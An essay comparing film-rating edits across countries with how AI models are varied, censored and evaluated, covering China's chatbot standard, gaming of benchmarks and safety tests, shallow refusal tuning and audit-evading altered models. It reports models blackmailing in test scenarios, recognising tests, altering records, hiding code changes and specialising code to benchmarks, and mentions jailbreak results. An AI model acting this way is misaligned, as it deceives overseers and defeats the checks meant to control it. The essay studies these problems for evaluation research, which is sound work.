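The British board is stricter than the American one in some ways but more lenient about swearing, as its 12A for *Aftersun* showed. A distributor that wants a film to reach young teenagers in both countries may have to remove blood for the British board and swearing for the American one.

The 2021 horror film *The Conjuring: The Devil Made Me Do It* got an 18 in the UK, so the distributor cut about ten seconds of bloody injury detail from a suicide scene and released the film as a 15. American cinemas showed the uncut film with an R. The distributor had less reason to cut it there, because an R shuts out fewer teenagers than a British 18.

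Melon Farmers lists the Irish cinema release as uncut and rated 16, but gives its running time as 111 minutes 44 seconds. That is one second longer than the British 15 version and nine seconds shorter than the uncut 18 version, so Irish cinemas may have shown the British edit. In that case, the Irish board was slightly stricter than the British one about the same footage. If Irish cinemas showed the uncut film, their board was more lenient.

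An edit that satisfies one board may not satisfy another. The distributor of the robot film *Bumblebee* (2018) removed about six seconds to get a PG instead of a 12A in the UK. Melon Farmers believes the distributor then sent the same edit to Australia, where the board gave it an M, a category aimed at viewers of about 15 and over. It became a PG there only after an appeal. In Ireland the distributor appealed against a 12A and lost.

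Sometimes two versions are on sale in the same country. Melon Farmers lists a 2021 British golf comedy both as *The Phantom of the Open*, rated 12A with some of the strong language cut, and as *The Fantastic Flitcrofts*, uncut and rated 15.

The makers of the Indian sports film *Bigil* (2019) deleted a stabbing, reduced some gory images and muted profane and defamatory words to get an Indian U/A, which allows children to attend with parental guidance. To get a 12A in the UK, the British distributor apparently started from that version and removed another seven minutes, including cocaine use and a threat with acid. An uncut version, rated 15 in the UK, runs 22 minutes longer than the 12A. Muting the defamatory words had little to do with the age of the audience, since defamation is a concern whoever is watching.

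Other cuts change what a film means. China has no age ratings, so a distributor there cannot keep a film uncut by accepting a stricter rating. In January 2022, viewers of the Chinese streaming service Tencent Video noticed that the American film *Fight Club* (1999) had a new ending. In the original, the main character watches skyscrapers blow up, as his followers planned. A short edit reversed this outcome in the Chinese version, which stopped before the explosions. A caption said that the police had arrested the criminals and prevented the bombing. Tencent restored most of the missing footage the following month, after widespread mockery.

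### China's test for chatbots

Chinese chatbots also cannot be released under a stricter category instead. A company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to assess such services and took effect in November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

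The standard lists 31 safety risks. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or undermining national unity. This group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

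The company builds three banks of test questions, and the assessors draw a random sample from each.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
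| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about China. The banks must also cover every language the service supports, and the company must update them at least once a month.

The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any other processing, so a filter that replaces bad answers would not help a company reach the 90% pass rate. The company would have to tune the model itself, which puts the restrictions into the weights.

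The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of test questions to improve the model, then test it again. If a company draws its final questions from the same bank, the model will have trained on the questions used to test it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which all develop models, helped draft the standard.

Companies run these tests themselves first, but the regulator also tries the product. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes the process from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, before the present standard. Companies submitted their test questions and results, a list of blocked keywords, and test accounts that let provincial officials question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the regulator passed this work to outside agencies. A company could go through several more rounds of tuning before the regulator was satisfied. One lawyer said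 that a company could not really fail, because it could always adjust the model and try again. Wes Craven similarly kept revising *Scream* until the ninth version received an R.

Some agencies now make a business of coaching chatbots for the test, much as tutors coach students for an exam, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. By the end of February 2026, companies had completed the filing for 796 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. That total doesn't measure how hard the test is, because the government doesn't publish unsuccessful applications.

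### Answers that depend on the language

The same model can answer the same political question differently in Chinese and in English. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measures how often models agree with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these talking points as the American models tested. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed 5% of them in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

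The difference was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

CAISI is not a neutral judge. In the DeepSeek announcement, the US commerce secretary called its work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But the academic researchers Pan and Xu found a similar pattern in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, when they put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the questions and the Western models at most 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political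 Alignment*. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu conclude that differences in technology and markets can't fully explain it.

Models from different companies are hard to compare because they differ in so many other ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared each model with itself instead. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government. One version was set in China, another in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even if the people would be rallying in support of the government.

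The researchers ran this experiment in both English and Chinese, so a user abroad who writes in English can still run into the restriction by asking about Beijing. Liu and colleagues also compared Chinese and American models directly, but that result is much less certain. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but with only eight models this could easily be chance.

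Counting refusals also misses models that answer but slant what they say. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested openly available models on subjects such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square killings. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English but refused to answer questions on some of the same subjects in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the 32 Chinese-language questions in the human review, but the reviewers classed 94% of its answers as party propaganda.

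Some of Frank's other results suggest that this is not simply a difference between Chinese and Western models. GLM-4, also from Zhipu, was accurate in 88% of its Chinese answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused some questions in Chinese after refusing none in English, which suggests that language can affect a model's answers even without Chinese rules. Small samples can also mislead. In a first screening with eight questions, an earlier Kimi model seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones. With 32 questions, the difference fell to nine percentage points.

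The same problem with refusal counts appears in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models for opinions on permissive and restrictive governments and found no significant difference in refusal rates between the two. But the models were more likely to advise against protesting when the government was restrictive.

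### Filters, weights and a re-edit in the other direction

The answer can also depend on how a question reaches the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API, which lets other software use the company's R1 model, returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk" for some of the 646 politically sensitive topics tested. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, reports errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max that suggest a filter on the server blocked the questions before they reached the model.

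Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filter. But Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the weights comes with every copy. *Bilingual Bias* cites earlier research in which R1's censorship also carried over to smaller models trained to imitate it.

Users outside the company often cannot tell which kind of restriction they have encountered. An error message suggests a filter, but a polite refusal could come from the model's weights, a filter or the standing instructions. Asking the API and a downloaded copy the same questions would help distinguish these causes, if both use the same weights.

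People who download a model can also retune it to remove its restrictions. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this to DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. It identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, gathered questions on them and tuned the model to give factual answers. It then published the new weights as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence.

Perplexity could not restore R1 the way an editor restores a film's missing footage, because it had no uncut version to work from. It had to choose the topics and supply the answers it considered good, so R1 1776 is a new version that reflects Perplexity's own editorial choices. It may well be more truthful about Tiananmen Square than R1 is, but a user would still want to test it on subjects outside Perplexity's list. Finding out how far this kind of tuning reaches would take experiments on the weights.

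### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one model as two products for different groups of users. According to "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

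An engineer who has to fix a weakness in a piece of software and a thief who wants to exploit it might use the same words to ask for help finding it. Anthropic can learn more about the user from an application for access than from the request, which is a reason to offer both versions.

The British golf comedy similarly had one version for a broad audience and another for adults and older teenagers. Nobody can recover the missing words from the 12A print, but someone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches everything its underlying model can do, which is the same as what Mythos can do. An evaluator who wants to learn what the model can do would therefore do better to test Mythos, and the findings would apply to both products.

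### Legal changes and undisclosed ones

Companies often have good reasons to offer different versions, such as having to obey the laws of each country they operate in. The horse falls in *Sholay* were cut from the British version to comply with British law. In January 2026 the social network X announced that it would stop its chatbot, Grok, from making images of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where such images are illegal. A block like this changes what users in those places can get, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

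Other companies vary a product by choice and tell people about it. Anthropic announced that Fable and Mythos have different safeguards, and customers who want Mythos know that it exists and how to apply. The BBFC publishes what Warner Bros changed in *Aquaman*, so a cinema-goer who cares about the missing blood can look it up.

Users should worry when they have no way of knowing that an answer would have been different in another language, in another country or through another service. This can happen even when a company obeys the law. Chinese rules require companies to restrict political content and to display the model's name and filing number on live products, according to Digital Policy Alert. The filing number shows that the product went through the official process, but not that its account of Tiananmen Square follows the party's line. DeepSeek's error message is more informative because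 it at least reveals that something is missing.

Undisclosed differences between versions also make it easier to pass an evaluation with a superficial change. If evaluators test only in English, a developer could correct the English answers and leave the Chinese ones unchanged. None of the studies shows that a Chinese company has done this on purpose. The differences between languages could also come from the training text, since Chinese websites are censored. The English score would mislead a Chinese-speaking user either way.

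### What a pass tells users elsewhere

The Chinese test covers 31 risks, but none is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, which worry American and British evaluators most. A pass in China is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in those areas, and CAISI's results suggest that the gap matters. NIST reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 came out before the Chinese standard took effect. More recently, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

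The same limit applies in the other direction. An American model with excellent results on biology and hacking tests could still give poor answers about politics in Arabic if nobody had tested those answers.

Even when two countries care about the same risk, a safety result from one applies in the other only if users in both get the same version of the model. CAISI notes that users who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. A German hospital that downloads a Chinese model will get any political restrictions the developer tuned into the weights for a Chinese regulator, but not the filters that protected users of the original service.

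## How developers can fit a model to a test

Suppose a developer tests a model with 500 harmful requests, and the model passes if it complies with no more than 25. If the model complies with about 6% of such requests, the developer should expect around 30 failures, which is too many. The developer could make the model safer. It could also get a pass while leaving the model about as harmful as before, by training the model on the test, submitting whichever of several variants happens to score best, filtering out the tested requests, choosing favourable settings or raising the limit.

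Most of the well-documented cases involve tests of ability, such as coding, or tests of which answers people prefer. These cases show how the methods work, but there is less evidence of companies using them to pass safety evaluations.

### Training on the test

The developer could tune the model's weights on the 500 requests, each paired with a refusal. An evaluator who uses the same requests will then see hardly any failures. But if the model has learned little beyond those requests, it will still comply with about 6% of other harmful requests.

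A model can also learn a test by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of public text. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a fix that passes automatic checks it can't see. The faults and the human programmers' fixes are public.

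OpenAI created this version of the benchmark but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only one task's identification code, Gemini recited the problem and its fix.

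The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concludes that such gains increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, though it doesn't estimate how many points this added. It also found that flawed problems lower scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as checks that required a function name the problem never mentioned.

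OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, where a high score can count against a model. A developer that wanted its model to seem safe would therefore gain nothing by training it on the answers. The developer would benefit more from checks that reject correct solutions, because they would hide some of the model's ability.

Developers can also fit a model to a test by training it on close copies of that test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with data from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers tuned the same small model three times, with a different share of Arena data in the training mix each time. They then tested each version on 500 other prompts from the site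 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in tuning | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score barely changed. Arena objects that an AI judge, rather than human voters, picked the winners. The exam tests knowledge, so it is also a poor check on whether the answers became more helpful. But the experiment shows that a developer can raise a score a lot without training on the exact test items.

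### Submitting the best of many variants

A developer can also make several variants of a model, test them all and submit the one with the best score. The developer doesn't need to see the test items. It may not even need to improve the model, because chance affects every score.

In the example, each item has a 6% chance of producing a failure. If the items are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of 25 failures or fewer:

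P(pass) = Σ C(500, k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(500 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 25, ≈ 0.20

Each term is the probability of exactly k failures, where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items fail. So a model that should fail the test passes about one time in five. The probability that ten independent variants all fail the test is 0.80^10, or about 0.11, so the probability that at least one passes is about 89%.

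| Independent variants tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

The variant that passes is no safer than the others and would again have only a one-in-five chance of passing on 500 new requests. By contrast, Wes Craven had to change *Scream* each time he resubmitted it.

Real variants are less independent than this. They usually start from the same weights and share most of their training, so they often fail on the same requests. Ten models that always gave the same answers would get the same score, so testing ten would be no better than testing one. If the variants differ only by chance, the true figure is therefore between 20% and 89%.

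Variants can also differ in quality. If one really complies with only 4% of harmful requests, the developer should choose it. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, makes this distinction, saying that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

Arena wrote the note in reply to Singh and colleagues, who had found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google tested ten. The site published a score only for the version a company released. To measure the advantage this gave, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

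Arena answers that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can keep the higher score benefits from noise. The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena says the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Its own simulation puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

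Arena has its own product to defend, but it based its simulation on real votes, which makes the smaller figure more believable as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. It also points out that the advantage fades as new votes arrive, and it promised to temporarily label scores "provisional" if a company had tested more than ten variants at once. The programmer Willison thought the reply missed the main point that companies could still choose their best performer and keep the other scores secret. When a developer runs a safety evaluation only once before release, there are no new votes to correct a lucky result.

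### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. Meta said the score came from an "experimental chat version", which ranked second on the site, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Meta's experimental version, which tended to write longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The tuning did change the behaviour that voters were judging, but Meta released a different model to the public.

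Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name and that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. Meta denied training on the benchmarks. However, The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

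The equivalent for *The End of Oak Street* would have been to show the BBFC the 12A cut and send cinemas the uncut film, which the 12A rating did not cover.

### Filtering the tested requests

A filter doesn't change the model's weights. In the example, a filter that recognised only five or six of the failing requests would probably be enough to pass the test. The evaluator would see those requests blocked, but the model would still comply with any harmful request the filter missed.

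Some developers publish guard models, which are separate AI models that screen requests for harmful content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several of them on 1,300 published test prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones.

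The paper suggests that the guard model was fitted too closely to public tests, and perhaps trained on them. The drop is too large to dismiss, but the published prompts were openly harmful, whereas the new ones used context to disguise the request. Some of the drop may have occurred because disguised requests are harder to catch. Testing new prompts that were openly harmful would have helped separate the two explanations.

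### Choosing the settings

The same version of a model can get different results under different test settings. An evaluator may test it with or without its filters, in English or Chinese, and with one or many attempts at each request. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and Chinese show how much the choice of language can matter.

The number of attempts could matter even more. If the model in the example has a 6% chance of complying each time, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes the same request ten times has a 46% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.94^10). A developer that reports results from one attempt per request would give an accurate figure for single attempts, but it would understate the risk from a criminal, who can easily repeat the request.

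Developers often have a say in these choices even when an outside body does the testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on confidential information. They add that public information rarely includes the exact test conditions or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. This describes what companies can do, but doesn't show how often they do it.

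### Moving the threshold

If the developer raised the limit from 25 failures to 30, the model in the example would pass slightly more than half the time, without any change to the model or its answers.

AI developers write the frameworks that set their own risk thresholds, whereas a film distributor can't rewrite the BBFC's guidelines. Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a test or a limit. OpenAI, for example, was right to abandon a coding benchmark that rejected correct answers. Moving a limit to let a particular model through is hard to document, because an outsider would need to know which results the company had already seen when it made the change.

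A company has even more freedom when it has not said in advance what result would stop a release. One example is Meta's release of its model Muse Spark in April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model refused 98% of the requests on one bioweapons test. But the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that it recognised test scenarios more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta found early signs that this recognition affected the model's behaviour on a small share of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Meta decided this was "not a blocking concern for release". That decision may have been right, but it would have been easier to check if Meta had published a limit beforehand.

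### Fitting a test without intending to

A developer can fit a model to a test without trying to deceive anyone. If the developer keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest, some of the changes kept will help only on the test.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports this in AI-written programs for graphics chips. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each tried to speed up a series of programs. Nobody had asked them to game the test. In every round, the model proposed a new program, and an automatic system measured its speed in a few known configurations and kept it only if it beat the previous best. After the last round, Gallego ran the winner in a configuration not used in the search.

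The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster in the known configurations. For 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the new configuration. In two of these cases, the hardware had no speed left to gain. The other 14 programs had in some way become too specialised for the known configurations. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 ran about eight times as fast as the original in the configurations it was tested on, but 10% slower in the new one.

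In that case the model had described its target as "the benchmark case", so it could evidently identify what the test measured. In another case, the same model's ten rounds of reasoning never mentioned the untested mode, yet its program ran at about a third of the original speed in that mode. An investigator who searched the model's notes for signs of cheating would have missed the second program, which performed worse than the first.

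Gallego also proves a limit on how far anyone can trust a score after repeated testing. Suppose a developer learns k yes-or-no results from a test of N randomly chosen items, each scored between 0 and 1. Then, with probability 1 − β, the final version's measured score exceeds its true score by no more than

r = √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

With ten results, 500 items and 95% confidence, r is about 0.10, so a measured failure rate of 5% guarantees only that the true rate is below about 15%. This guarantee holds whatever the developer intends, and because it covers the worst case, the real error will usually be smaller.

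The experiment used one type of chip, with a single search for each combination of model and task. Seventy percent of the improvements carried over, and none of the tests concerned safety. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often safety tuning goes wrong in this way. But a developer that retunes a model until its refusal score passes is using the same kind of selection.

### Evidence from safety evaluations

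The clearest case in a safety evaluation comes from Anthropic's blackmail tests, which put models in fictional scenarios where harmful behaviour was the only way to achieve their goals. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

Anthropic then trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to the test. It reported that the measured rate of bad behaviour fell, but the model did no better on separate automated audits that the training had not imitated. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

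At least one released model seems to have had a version of this problem. According to notes on Anthropic's work by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), training on artificial test scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in situations unlike the test.

This is good evidence that a developer can fit a model to a safety test, since Anthropic had little to gain by publicising the weakness, but it is still one company's account of its own models. Neither this case nor the guard model's poor result on new prompts shows that a developer deliberately tuned a product to mislead a safety evaluator. The evidence that companies have gamed leaderboards is considerably stronger.

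### Training against known failures

A developer accused of fitting its model to a test can reasonably reply that companies improve safety largely by finding failures and training against them. If an evaluator discovers that a model will explain how to make a poison, the company should train it to refuse. Leaving the fault in place to avoid fitting the model to the test would be irresponsible.

Anthropic's later work supports this reply, provided the training teaches something broader than the test. The company built a second set of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These were much less like the blackmail scenarios, where the model itself faces the temptation. According to ice-ice-bear, 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved the blackmail score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model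 also did better on the separate audits. Developers need held-out tests because they could not have distinguished the two kinds of training by the blackmail score alone.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. It says researchers who later put AI agents from several developers into new simulated workplaces still found other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code.

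## Whether safety tuning changes more than the tested answers

Anthropic's training changed what its models do in the blackmail test. A critic could still call the change superficial in any of three senses.

After safety tuning, a model may still fail on requests equivalent to the ones in the test (untested failures). For example, it might refuse to explain how to make a poison but comply when the user words the request differently. The old behaviour may also come back after a small modification to the model, such as a little further training (easy reversal). Or the model may still be able to do the harmful thing without showing it (retained ability).

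A model can have one of these problems without the others. For example, it might refuse every possible wording of the poison request while the recipe is still stored in its weights.

Users of an online service can send the model text but can't alter its weights. Failures on prompts the evaluation didn't test matter most in this setting, because anyone who finds the right wording can exploit them. How much harm such a failure can do depends partly on which harmful abilities the model still has after safety tuning. How easily further training can undo the tuning matters less, unless someone steals the weights or the developer's own later training weakens the model's safety.

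If a model can be downloaded, it matters much more that safety tuning is easy to reverse and leaves the model's abilities in place, because anyone can modify the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even harmless training data can accidentally erode a model's safeguards, and that a later fix reaches only the users who install it. They add that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to retrain, so the risk of deliberate misuse of those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

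### Refusals a few words deep

By 2024 there was good evidence that safety tuning could be easy to reverse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared tuned and untuned versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma. Tuning had mostly changed the first few tokens of the models' answers to harmful requests, and the two versions were much more alike further into an answer.

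The untuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Tuning could therefore produce a high refusal score by teaching the model little more than how to start a reply.

Qi and colleagues suggest that nothing in ordinary training makes the tuning affect more than the opening words of an answer. People who write example answers do not start explaining a crime and then refuse, so the model never learns to stop halfway. If it doesn't refuse at the start, it may well carry on. A small amount of harmful retraining also changed the opening words most, which helps explain why it could undo the safety tuning so quickly.

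Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this with examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and the resulting model often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains models on examples in a planned order. Across three models, this made harmful continuations less likely throughout the answer, with a total effect about three times that of standard tuning.

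*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that the evidence is consistent with shallow tuning in selected models but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of an unchanged model.

### Models built to pass an audit

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built three models that came close to passing every ordinary test while still being very easy to turn harmful. They retrained small open models that already refused most harmful requests, so that each would keep refusing in ordinary use but comply when the researchers slightly disturbed its internal state. The training also kept each model's everyday answers close to those of the original.

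The researchers then gave the original and altered models two kinds of static audit, which test a model without changing it. One consisted of harmless questions, direct harmful requests and harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks. The other used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity while it answers. The probe was trained to tell refusals from harmful answers, and its scores for the original and altered models differed by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

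Finally, they disturbed the models' internal states. The table shows the share of requests that received harmful answers, first for the original model and then for the altered one.

| Model | Direct requests | Disguised requests | After a deliberate disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 3% / 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 9% / 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% / 5% | 20% / 27% | 48% / 82% |

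Random disturbances of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12% of requests, so the altered models had a specific weakness and were not just fragile. Harmful retraining also made them unsafe faster than it did the original models.

The altered Llama model failed on five of 15 disguised requests, while the original failed on none, a difference that might have worried a careful auditor. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to chance, because the sample was small and the altered Gemma model did better than its original. They may be right, but a longer list of disguised requests would have been a fairer test of whether the Llama model passed.

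Examining the models' internal states did reveal the difference. Halfway through processing a harmful request, the altered models' states were almost the same as those of openly harmful models, even when the altered models went on to refuse. But the researchers could see this only because they had built the harmful models for comparison, and an outside auditor would not normally have such a model.

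These models show that such a gap is possible, but the researchers had to train for it. To see whether the gap occurs in ordinary models, they ran similar checks on four released models with safety tuning and one whose tuning someone had removed. Only one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, showed signs of the problem, and they were modest. It gave harmful answers to 16 of 60 requests after a targeted disturbance and to eight after a random one. The other three showed no clear difference, and one of them, which its developers had specially hardened, refused throughout. Four models are too few to say how common the weakness is, but the survey gives no reason to think ordinary safety tuning usually creates it.

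### Abilities that stay in the weights

The 12A print of *The Hunger Games* doesn't contain the blood that its distributor painted out. Tuning usually removes much less from a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described the effect of further training as a "wrapper" around abilities that it rarely alters.

Researchers tried to keep a model from ever acquiring a dangerous ability. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats, along with a good deal of harmless biology. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests.

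The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering is more like not filming a scene than cutting one.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance by a search tool. A model without that knowledge in its weights is therefore safer on its own than in a product that can look things up.

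Another approach is to measure the ability that refusals hide. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test done before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model. The researchers retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested that copy, so the released model's refusals could not lower the measured ability. The copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

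*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that such tests are still uncommon for open models and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. For closed models, some evaluators use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals.

### The same model, different safety scores

A model's safety score can change during its development, even without an attacker. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its weights at several stages of training. The model has an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning first. The researchers sent both branches requests from two public benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had another AI model judge whether the final answers were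 unsafe.

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After tuning on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final version | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On SORRY-Bench, the final Instruct model gave about a tenth as many unsafe answers as the model before tuning. But its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled between the first stage of tuning and the release, so a developer that tested only the early version would have underestimated the risk from the released one. The Think models had higher rates than the Instruct models at the same stages, but the two branches also had different training data and aims, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

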